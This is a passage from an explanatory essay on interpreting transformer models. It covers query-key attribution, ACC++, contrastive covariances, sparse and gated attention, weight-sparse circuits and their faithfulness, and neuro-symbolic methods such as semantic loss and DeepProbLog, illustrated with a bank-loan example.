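Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The researchers traced the answer backwards and found a small set of heads that carried "Sally" from its first occurrence to the end of the prompt. The heads' scores came partly from a general preference for names and partly from a feature for names of aunts and uncles.

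Researchers reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature at the word "Sally", but only where it entered the attention heads' query-key calculation. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". Because the value that the heads could copy stayed the same, this result is good evidence that the feature helped direct their attention.

The researchers then asked how the first "Sally" had acquired this feature. Other heads had attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt", mainly because a feature for first names matched one for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads filled the role of the previous-token head in the three-step account, but they matched kinds of words as well as positions.

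When the aunt was called Mary Sue and the prompt ended with "Aunt Mary", two matches contributed to the attention on "Sue". One linked "Mary" to a feature for the token after "Mary", as in a standard induction head. The other linked features for aunts' and uncles' names at both positions. Kamath and colleagues consider even this account a great oversimplification, and they did not study how the model would choose between several aunts by their position in the text.

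#### A multiple-choice question

Another prompt was a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Claude answered "B". The heads that carried "B" to the answer responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of that option. Part of that response came from the constant bias term on the query side, which suggests that the heads attend more to correct answers in any context. Another part came from features that signal a multiple-choice answer is due.

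To test the mechanism, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B. In two other versions of the experiment, they also added the feature to option A or option C. They varied the strength of the intervention, tracked how the model's answer changed, and concluded that the results supported the mechanism. A heatmap could have shown the attention on option B, but not that a representation of correctness drew it there.

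The explanation still does not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. In the graph, features for 1945 appeared to combine with features for the end of the war, but the researchers could not trace this further because the autoencoders' errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

#### Is a banana yellow?

When the model checked a statement about a banana's colour, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they clashed. The researchers had expected the model to recall "yellow" first and then compare it with the colour in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of this. When they suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side, in a prompt that said yellow, attention moved from the matching heads to the clashing ones and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish correct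 from incorrect sums.

This case is difficult to interpret from a heatmap, especially one averaged over heads, because the heatmap could show a link between the colour and "banana" for both prompts, even though the link supports "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. Which heads attend matters here as much as the position they attend to.

#### What the scores leave out

Query-key attribution explains a token's score, but the token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, because the softmax compares them. In the loan example, "Missed" has a score of 3.2 after the usual scaling. If the only other token scores 1, "Missed" receives a weight of 0.90. If the other token scores 5, it receives 0.14. The table of feature pairs for "Missed" is identical in both cases. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a weight may require knowing why the head did not attend elsewhere.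 Their method calculates negative contributions at every position, but a researcher has to search through them by hand for the ones that matter.

They also label each head by its role in the prompt under study and do not expect it to have only that role elsewhere. The examples are case studies, so they can't show how often the method would clearly explain an arbitrary prompt.

### Tracing the signals behind a weight

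A second method finds the causes of attention without training an autoencoder. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, start from the fact that one can split a head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, by singular value decomposition. The score between an attending position d and a source position s is then

score = Σ σₖ · (x_d · uₖ) · (vₖ · x_s), summed over all pairs k,

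where σₖ is the strength of pair k. Each pair works as a channel. An earlier component can affect the head's attention by writing along uₖ at the attending position or along vₖ at the source position.

In their conference poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella looked for the smallest set of components and channels without which a head would not have attended to a given token. They replaced the softmax with the token's score minus the average score of competing tokens, because they could divide this difference exactly among the channels and components. The calculation needs only one run of the model. Intervening on the signals they identified affected the model's performance, and some of these signals produced attention sinks.

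The average of the competing tokens' scores only roughly approximates the softmax, in which one high-scoring competitor can take most of the attention. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore developed a version, ACC++, that works with the attention weight itself. It treats every combination of a component and a channel as a possible signal and ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the weight. It then removes them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the weight drops below a threshold, which might be 2.5/20, or 0.125, when there are 20 tokens to attend to. The removed signals are the explanation. Because each removal also changes the competing tokens' scores, ACC++ accounts for the competition that query-key attribution leaves out.

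Repeating the process for each earlier head produces a circuit for a single prompt. On sentences in which Gemma-2 2B had to predict who received an object, the average circuit had 215 connections, compared with 7,086 using the original method. In GPT-2 small, it had 154, compared with 639.

ACC++ continues until the attention weight has fallen, so every explanation it produces passes the test of lowering that weight. Changes in the model's answers provide more independent evidence. Franco and colleagues found that altering the selected signals changed performance on the same kind of sentence more than altering random signals did, even though the residual-stream vectors stayed almost the same (their cosine similarity was close to 0.99, where 1 means they point the same way). The circuits also overlapped with those earlier researchers had found by other methods.

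In one comparison, GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence about Jack and Kelly in which Jack gives someone a basketball. A late head attended to "Kelly", which four earlier heads had each marked with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". In a similar sentence about Justin and Daniel, the correct name came first in the pair, so that signal could not identify it. The late head still did the same job, but used more general cues about sentence structure, a difference that an attention map would not have shown.

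These descriptions are less well supported than the circuits. A language model wrote each one from texts in which the signal was strong, and a language model also judged whether it fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful description, compared with 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. ACC++ can also show that a feed-forward layer wrote a signal, but not what caused the layer to write it.

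### Testing for a chosen feature

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, work in the other direction. They choose a feature that might guide a head's attention and then look for it in the queries and keys. Suppose the feature is whether an item belongs to the category that a prompt asks for. They collect many queries q and keys k in which the category matches and many in which it doesn't, and calculate

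ΔC = average of qkᵀ when it matches − average of qkᵀ when it doesn't.

Here qkᵀ is a table of every query entry multiplied by every key entry. If the two sets differ only in the chosen feature, everything else cancels out. The main directions of ΔC then show where the feature lies in the queries and keys.

The researchers first tried this on small attention heads trained on artificial data with known features. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each feature, as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the features apart. When they swapped the relevant parts of two tokens' keys, all the attention moved from one token to the other. In heads with too few dimensions, the features overlapped and the method no longer separated them properly.

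They then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, took up one dimension. Swapping this five-dimensional part of the keys moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal much more effectively than swapping five random dimensions. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use features the researchers had not identified.

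Another task listed objects in boxes and asked which box held the jam. A model can find the box through the word "jam" or through the object's place in the list. Lee and colleagues found separate parts of the queries and keys for the word and the order. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. They also divided each attention score into shares for the word and the order, plus an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order share partly favoured the wrong box, an error that might have gone unnoticed in the final attention weights.

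The remainder is useful because it shows how incomplete the explanation is. The main drawback is that someone has to think of the feature beforehand, and the model may not divide information up as people do. Query-key attribution is more likely to find something unexpected, as it did with the banana, but it depends on autoencoders that reproduce the model imperfectly. ACC++ avoids both problems, but the directions it finds still need describing, and in the largest model tested, most of them did not get a convincing description.

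### What this adds to a heatmap

All three methods produce explanations of attention that an experiment can refute. A heatmap of the bank's model might show that a head attended strongly to "hospital". A query-key explanation might add that it did so because a feature for financial hardship matched one for credit decisions. The bank could then suppress the hardship feature in that head's query-key circuit and check whether the attention or the decision changes. If neither does, the explanation is probably wrong, unless other heads have compensated.

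So far, researchers have mostly tested such explanations on short prompts with one- or two-word answers, where it is easy to tell whether an intervention worked. A page about someone's finances would involve many more heads and features. Even a successful explanation would cover only part of the computation. In the quiz question, the researchers could trace the model's attention to a feature for correct answers, but they could not explain how the model had worked out which answer was correct. Similarly, the bank might be able to tell the applicant that the model had treated her hospital stay as a sign of hardship, but not why.

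## Transformers designed to be easier to read

Ordinary training rewards a model for accurate predictions, whether or not people can follow how it reaches them. Some researchers have therefore changed the model or its training so that it needs less explaining afterwards, as Rudin recommends. Earlier designs gave attention weights a clearer meaning. More recent ones remove most of a model's connections, in the hope that people can understand those that remain.

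### Models built around attention

Attention explained recurrent networks poorly in the 2019 tests partly because the encoder had mixed information from different words before the attention layer weighted them. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) had already introduced a medical model that avoids this. It predicts heart failure from a patient's past visits, each recorded as a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. A single linear step turns each visit's codes into a vector. Two recurrent networks then process the visits from latest to earliest, but only to produce weights. One gives each visit an attention weight α, and the other gives it a vector β, which scales each entry of the visit's vector and can reverse its sign. The model adds up the weighted vectors, and a linear final layer W turns the total into a score.

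Once the weights are fixed, everything else is linear, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per code:

contribution = α · W(β ⊙ e),

where e is the code's vector and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose a visit has α = 0.6 and β = (0.5, −0.5), and W simply adds the two entries. A code for an irregular heartbeat with the vector (2, 1) contributes 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.30. A code for a drug with the vector (0.4, 1.2) contributes 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.24. A heatmap would shade the whole visit at 0.6, whereas the contributions show that one code raised the score and the other lowered it. In tests on the records of a large American health system, RETAIN was about as accurate as ordinary recurrent networks.

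A doctor can check how the contributions add up to the score, but not why a visit received its weight, because the recurrent networks that produce α and β are as opaque as any others. Suppose a new diagnosis makes them cut the old visit's weight from 0.6 to 0.2. The heartbeat code's contribution falls from 0.30 to 0.10, but the formula doesn't attribute this drop to the new diagnosis.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which Lim, Arık and colleagues introduced in 2019 for forecasting quantities such as electricity demand, uses one set of values for all heads in its attention layer and averages their outputs. The average of the heads' attention maps therefore describes what the layer passes on, which it does not in an ordinary transformer, where each head has its own values. If two heads give yesterday's demand weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the averaged map shows 0.5, and the layer collects exactly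 half of yesterday's value vector. But a recurrent layer has already mixed neighbouring time steps, so the label "yesterday" is only approximate.

*Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer* (Qiang et al., 2023) instead trains an interpreter alongside an image classifier. As Mondal and Jagtap describe it, the classifier predicts from a special summary token, while the interpreter predicts from the image patches through a single attention head. Training rewards accuracy, agreement between the two predictions, and similarity between the two components' attention. The interpreter's maps outperformed post-hoc methods on deletion tests with photographs of objects and faces. Those results are better evidence of faithfulness than the interpreter's agreement with the classifier. However, the transformer's layers mix the patches before they reach the interpreter.

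### Attention with exact zeros

The softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a pale word on a heatmap may still have passed something on. Sparsemax, which Choi and colleagues mention as an option for RETAIN, replaces the softmax with

weight = max(score − τ, 0),

where τ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to one. For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, τ is 0.5 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The softmax would give 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. A related family of functions, entmax, covers the range between the two. A zero guarantees only that nothing passed directly from that position through that head.

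In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made attention much sparser in already trained language models. They added a gate to every connection between two positions. Each gate is either open or closed, and the query and key set the probability that it is open. Further training minimised the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction error at a target. Whenever the error fell below the target, the pressure to close gates increased.

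GPT-2 kept only 0.22 per cent of its attention connections, less than one per position in each head, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44 per cent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. A head that can close all its gates should not need an attention sink.

The researchers then looked for the smallest circuits that accounted for 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer on simple tasks. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the few heads it needed had the attention pattern of induction heads.

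This doesn't prove that the original models' other connections were useless, because the extra training may have moved some of their work elsewhere. The sparse maps therefore explain only the sparse model, so a bank would have to use that model for its decisions. The applicant would see far fewer links between words, but the feed-forward layers would be as hard to read as before.

### Learning what attention may pass on

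Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, start from the observation that an item can match a query without being useful for the prediction. Their design gives each item a second number, a gate g between 0.05 and 1, which the model computes from the query and the item's key:

output = Σ α · g · v, summed over all items.

The gates in Qwen3-Next act on a head's combined output, so they can't distinguish between items. Here each item has its own gate, g, so a developer can display α · g instead of the attention weight α alone. If "hospital" had an attention weight of 0.9 and a gate of 0.05, its displayed value would be 0.045.

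Yu and Ha tested the design on HotpotQA, where the model had to distinguish sentences that support an answer from distractors. Without gates, attention favoured the distractors, averaging 0.0129 on supporting sentences, 0.0136 on distractors chosen to be misleading and 0.0194 on random ones. The learned gates averaged 0.89 for supporting sentences, 0.51 for misleading distractors and 0.47 for random ones, although training included no target values for the gates.

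The gates had much less effect on the model's choices. The share of wrongly selected sentences fell from 22.7 to 22.2 per cent, and the ranking of the evidence improved in four of five training runs. Yu and Ha also compared gated and ungated versions in 32 combinations of dataset and model, covering tasks such as predicting links in a network. The gates made the results worse in 12 of them. In HotpotQA the gates were clearly a better guide to relevance than the attention weights, but like those weights, they have no positive or negative sign.

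### Forcing most parameters to zero

None of these designs makes the feed-forward layers readable. Elhage and others (2022) tried to do this by making the neurons in a layer compete, so that a few would dominate and each would stand for one concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that this only partly worked because the losing neurons still carried weak mixtures of many concepts, which a later normalisation step could amplify. Barez and colleagues see this as a reason to constrain the whole network.

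Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI designed small transformers to be easier to interpret in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). "Weight" here means a model parameter, not an attention weight. They trained the models on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest entries in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

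The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, a pruning program searched for a circuit, the smallest set of parts that could do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar prediction error.

The clearest example is the circuit that closes a piece of quoted text. In Python, text that opens with a single quote must close with one, and likewise for double quotes. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and 9 connections:

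1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects any opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. The query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type. The model then predicts the matching quote.

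This explains why the head attends to the quote and what it passes on. When the researchers removed only the circuits, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

Researchers put their explanation of a circuit for closing nested lists to a harder test by predicting errors on inputs they had not used to find the circuit. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean that the list is nested. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The complete model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

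At a given model size, setting more parameters to zero made the circuits smaller and easier to read but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero parameters fixed improved both. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge a year later. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable capability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train leading models this way. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of even the small models remain unexplained.

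Removing parameters from an existing model would take less compute than training a sparse one, but it doesn't necessarily make the model easier to read. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that it made the circuits in image transformers larger on average. Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one and learned to translate between their internal vectors. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type of quote. They call these results preliminary. Ordinary models may also be less tangled than this work assumes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that the neurons in ordinary models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

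### Are the circuits faithful?

Pruning finds a small set of parts that can do a task when everything else is frozen, but the complete model may do the task differently. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though on a third the advantage was smaller and less consistent. The circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found several signs that they did not match how the models worked.

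One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to continue a phrase such as "when Leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No model had learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Pruning can evidently assemble a circuit for something that the model doesn't do, although this circuit was larger than the one for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", which needed about 10 nodes.

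Other circuits worked differently from the complete model. In one complete model, a head attended strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit contained no queries or keys for that head, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still chose the right pronoun because the values left in it responded almost exclusively to names. Someone reading only this circuit would conclude that the attention pattern didn't matter. Some nodes also changed meaning, such as one that responded to male names in the complete model and to female names in the circuit.

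Drori's last test used sentences such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In every sentence used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the complete model was right 81 per cent of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit accurate enough to keep. Many of these circuits almost always failed on the same-gender sentences because they chose the opposite gender to the second name.

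Gao and colleagues had already warned that their ablation test was not a perfect measure of faithfulness. An important difference in Drori's experiments is that Drori set the removed parts to zero instead of their average, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. One commenter on the post reported that averages generally gave smaller circuits, but called the evidence that nodes changed their behaviour "very crisp". Another commenter had seen similar problems with a different method. If pruning can remove many parts at once, it can choose parts whose effects cancel out, which makes a wrong circuit look right. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which parts outside the circuit to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it works under the worst choice.

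Drori presents the results as evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. The results cast most doubt on the claim that the circuits are 16 times smaller, because that figure is based on circuits that nobody checked individually. The list circuit is better supported because it correctly predicted mistakes by the full model.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem when they asked whether a sparse model and an ordinary one share a circuit. They trained both to predict steps in simple logical proofs and compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each. The two sets overlapped a lot when a fixed rule broke ties in score, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random, so much of the apparent similarity had come from the fixed rule.

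### Explaining one parameter at a time

A circuit describes a parameter's role in one task, but the same parameter may do something else on other inputs. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether a short rule could describe when a single parameter matters across all kinds of text the model was trained on. They set the parameter to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules for what those places had in common. For one parameter, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

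They scored each rule by switching the parameter back on only where the rule held, and then only where it did not. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0000 with the parameter and 2.0010 without it. If switching it on only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.0002, that recovers 80 per cent of the effect. If switching it on only where the rule does not hold lowers the loss to 2.0009, that recovers 10 per cent. The score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all positions, a limit that excludes rules that hold almost everywhere.

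The researchers tested the rules on text that the language model had not seen when it wrote them. The table shows the share of nonzero parameters, sampled from the feed-forward layers, that had a passing rule:

| Model | One sample of new text | Reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | 9.0% | 1.5% |
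| Pythia-70M, ordinary | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models did much better, and their relative advantage was larger on the stricter test. This evidence doesn't depend on pruning, so Drori's objections don't apply to it. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the four models.

Even so, about 85 per cent of the nonzero parameters in the most readable model had no reliable rule. Some may have a role that the rules can't express, because the rules are mostly based on a word and its immediate neighbours and can't easily describe a condition such as being inside an open quotation. A rule that passes also describes only when a parameter matters. The rule about "import" and "from", for example, identifies the words at which the parameter has an effect, but not what the model computes with it.

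## Rules as training signals and rules applied at decision time

Even in the sparsest transformers, researchers have to discover after training what each part does. Neuro-symbolic systems instead start from symbols and rules that people have already chosen and named. Rules used only to guide training change the network's parameters and are not used again, but a program that applies rules to every new case can leave a rule trace for readers to inspect.

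The computer scientist Henry Kautz classified hybrid systems by how their neural and symbolic parts connect. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, describe Kautz's six patterns, and three of them are enough to show the difference:

- Rules or constraints shape the training of a neural network.
- A neural network passes its output to a symbolic program.
- A symbolic program calls a neural network when it needs to recognise something.

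When rules only shape training, the developer deploys an ordinary network. In the other two arrangements, the symbolic program still runs after deployment and takes part in every decision.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

To train a network with a rule, one needs a number that measures how badly the network breaks it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived such a number from the network's output probabilities. If one sets each symbol to true or false at random, using these probabilities, the rule will hold with some probability. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

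semantic loss = −log Σ (Π pᵢ · Π (1 − pⱼ)).

The sum covers every way of satisfying the rule. In each, i runs over the true symbols and j over the false ones.

Suppose the bank's network has three outputs, "approve", "refuse" and "refer to an officer", and the rule is that exactly one is true. The network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| The one true symbol | Calculation | Probability |
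|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Refuse | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Refer to an officer | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.024 |

The rule holds with probability 0.582, so the loss is 0.54. If the probabilities were 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss would fall to 0.15. The loss would be the same if the network gave the 0.95 to "refuse" instead. Training with the rule therefore moves the network toward a single answer, but it needs other training data to learn which answer is right.

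The semantic loss penalty needs no correct answers, so it can also use unlabelled examples. It raised a network's accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent when 100 images of handwritten digits were labelled. A simpler penalty that only discouraged uncertainty reached 96.3 per cent, so most of this gain did not depend on the logic. When every image had a label, the semantic loss made no real difference.

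Xu and colleagues also tried rules that are much harder to satisfy. In one task, the network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid, and the rule required the marked edges to form a valid path. In another, it had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi from that person's ranking of six others, and the rule required the output to be a proper ranking.

| Task | Follows the rule, without penalty | Follows the rule, with penalty | Fully correct, without penalty | Fully correct, with penalty |
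|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 7.0% | 69.9% | 5.6% | 28.5% |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7% | 55.3% | 1.0% | 13.6% |

These are large improvements, but about 30 per cent of the predicted paths were still invalid. A penalty lets training reduce other errors by allowing some violations of the rule, so it can't guarantee that the network's output will satisfy the rule on a new input.

Adding a rule to training as a penalty doesn't make the network's reasoning easier to follow. Anyone can check that a finished path satisfies the rule, but the check doesn't show how the network found the path or whether it would have found the same one without the rule. The penalty and the ordinary error measure both change the same parameters during training, and the trained network contains no record of which one caused each change.

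### Degrees of truth in traffic scenes

*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that semantic loss works only for propositional logic. Propositional logic uses complete statements that are true or false, and cannot directly express a general rule about all objects of some kind. Logic Tensor Networks, which Serafini and Garcez introduced in 2016, allow such rules by giving every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

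*ESRA* (Russo, Morra and colleagues, 2024) uses rules to train a transformer that describes traffic scenes. For each picture, the model produces triples of a subject, a relationship and an object, such as "car, driving in, road". Most of the rules exclude impossible combinations. One amounts to "if the subject is the sky and the object is a road, the relationship is not 'watching'".

Suppose the model is 0.9 sure of the sky and 0.9 sure of the road. The version of "and" in ESRA adds the two numbers and subtracts 1, so the "if" part is true to degree 0.8. If the model gives "watching" a probability of 0.7, the "then" part is true to degree 0.3. Leaving out a small adjustment for numerical stability, the truth of the complete rule is

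1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

Training adjusts the model to raise this number. The number rises if the model gives less probability to "watching", which is the purpose of the rule, but it also rises if the model becomes less sure that it is looking at the sky.

Another drawback of degrees of truth is that two logically equivalent wordings of a rule can give different numbers. When Xu and colleagues tried a similar approach for comparison, one of their two wordings of "exactly one is true" always came out as 1, so a network could learn nothing from it. Semantic loss gives the same number for all equivalent wordings.

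The choice of rules also affected the model's performance. Russo and colleagues first forbade every combination that did not occur in the training data, about 22,700 in all. People who reviewed the combinations by hand forbade only about 15,800, and the model did better with these rules. The automatic rules had evidently trained the model to treat anything missing from a small dataset as impossible.

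On new images, ESRA's top 100 predictions per image included 22.8 per cent of the labelled relationships, averaged across relationship types, compared with 18.8 per cent for the same transformer without rules. In the top 20 predictions, ESRA did slightly worse, with 11.3 per cent compared with 11.7. The rules therefore helped mainly with less confident predictions.

ESRA uses its logical rules only in training, whereas other researchers have used Logic Tensor Networks to refine predictions at decision time. Mondal and Jagtap write that one can trace ESRA's decisions back to "the logical axioms that shaped its learning", but this is true only in a weak sense. If ESRA labels a scene "person, riding, bicycle", an engineer can list the rules that influenced its parameters and confirm that the triple breaks none of them, but can't show that any of those rules led to this prediction.

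### Adding knowledge about words

Symbolic knowledge can also be as simple as a dictionary that marks words as positive or negative. Mondal and Jagtap describe a study by Baran and others that compared two ways of giving such knowledge to transformers that classify sentiment. HurtBERT runs entries from a word list through a small recurrent network and joins the result to BERT's vectors shortly before the final classification. This often didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse. SentiLARE adds parts of speech and polarity scores at an earlier stage of training, when the model learns to fill in missing words. It consistently beat models without this knowledge, especially on small and medium-sized datasets.

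Mondal and Jagtap conclude that a transformer benefits from symbolic knowledge only if the knowledge is part of what it learns to do. The comparison gives some support for this, but the two models also use different word lists and build on different transformers, so the stage at which the knowledge is applied may not be the only reason their results differ.

SentiLARE is the more successful design, but it is harder to inspect than HurtBERT. HurtBERT looks words up when it makes a decision, so a reader can see which dictionary entries the network received, though not how it used them. SentiLARE absorbed its dictionary's scores into millions of parameters during training. A user who finds that the dictionary marks "sick" as negative, and wants SentiLARE to treat it as praise, would have to retrain the model.

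### Rules that work out the answer

Applying a rule at decision time doesn't necessarily produce a full explanation. The simplest way to do it is with a filter that checks each of a network's outputs and blocks or repairs those that break a rule. Marra and colleagues contrast this with training penalties, which encourage compliance without enforcing it. A filter can show which rule an output broke, but not why the network produced that output. Its guarantee also depends on what the network detects, since a rule about stopping at red lights has no effect if the network doesn't recognise the light.

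Rules explain more when the system derives its answer from them. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended a logic programming language so that its programs can call neural networks. They did this with the neural predicate, a logical statement, such as "this image shows a 3", whose probability a neural network supplies. Their main example adds two handwritten digits with a single rule:

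addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, N1), digit(Y, N2), Z is N1 + N2.

In words, images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit N1, Y shows the digit N2, and Z is N1 + N2. The network only has to recognise digits, because the rule contains the arithmetic.

Suppose the network thinks the first image is a 3 (0.8) or a 5 (0.2), and the second a 5 (0.9) or a 3 (0.1). There are four possible readings:

| First image | Second image | Sum | Probability |
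|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

The system gives the sum 8 a probability of 0.74, which is the total for two derivations that a person can read, 3 + 5 (0.72) and 5 + 3 (0.02). A person who sees that the first image is really a 5 can correct that one symbol. The probability of 8 then drops to 0.1 and the probability of 10 rises to 0.9, with no retraining.

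The extended account, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), sets out how the program reaches such a number:

1. It works backwards from the question to find the relevant rules and facts. If the question is whether two images add up to 1, it keeps only the digits 0 and 1, because nothing larger can contribute.
2. It runs the neural network on each image to get the probabilities of those digits.
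3. It rewrites the rules as one logical formula that is true whenever the answer is.
4. It compiles the formula into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that has nothing to do with the circuits inside transformers. Each "and" becomes a multiplication and each "or" an addition.
5. It puts the probabilities into the circuit and calculates the result.

The same calculation trains the network, even though the training data contains only the sums, not the digits. Suppose the correct sum for the two images above is 8. Raising the probability that the first image is a 3 by 0.01 would raise the probability of 8 by 0.009, because the second image is very likely a 5. Raising the probability that the first image is a 5 by the same amount would add only 0.001. Training therefore pushes the network towards reading the first image as a 3.

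In tests, DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network that classified each pair of images directly into one of the 19 possible sums. After training on single digits, it could add three-digit numbers with a small change to the rules, though somewhat less accurately because errors in recognising digits compounded.

DeepProbLog's training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the answer is true, which is the same kind of quantity as the semantic loss. The two methods can use the same type of compiled circuit. With semantic loss, the developer no longer needs the circuit after training, but DeepProbLog uses it for every answer, so it can show how it got from the digits to the sum.

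The system can't show how it got from the pixels to the digits. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the logic and the network as interacting with "both sides treating the other as a black box". The logic receives a probability of 0.8 for "3" but has no access to the strokes or network parameters that produced it.

#### Facts that depend on each other

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.9 assumes independence, which is reasonable for two separate images but was a poor assumption for the loan applicant's two signs of delinquency, which tend to occur together. Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that neuro-symbolic systems require independent symbols, and note that DeepProbLog's rules can make facts depend on a shared cause.

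In an example from the DeepProbLog papers, an alarm goes off if there is an earthquake (probability 0.2) or a burglary (0.1), so it goes off with probability 0.28. Mary hears it with probability 0.5 and John with probability 0.4, and anyone who hears it calls. Mary therefore calls with probability 0.14 and John with probability 0.112. If their calls were independent, both would call with probability 0.016. The program gives 0.056 because both calls depend on the same alarm. The bank could likewise make its two facts about delinquency depend on a shared cause, such as a lost job.

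### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named concepts through which all information must pass before the final decision. It gives a network readable symbols without a logic program. The network first predicts the concepts, and a final step, which can be a simple weighted sum, turns them into a decision. People usually label the concepts in the training data, so the network learns "recent delinquency" from examples labeled that way. DeepProbLog, by contrast, has to infer the digits from the sums.

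With a concept bottleneck, the bank could at last tell the applicant whether her time in hospital had counted for or against her. Suppose the final step refuses anyone whose score is above zero:

score = 2 × (recent delinquency) + 1 × (many delinquent accounts) − 3 × (temporary hardship).

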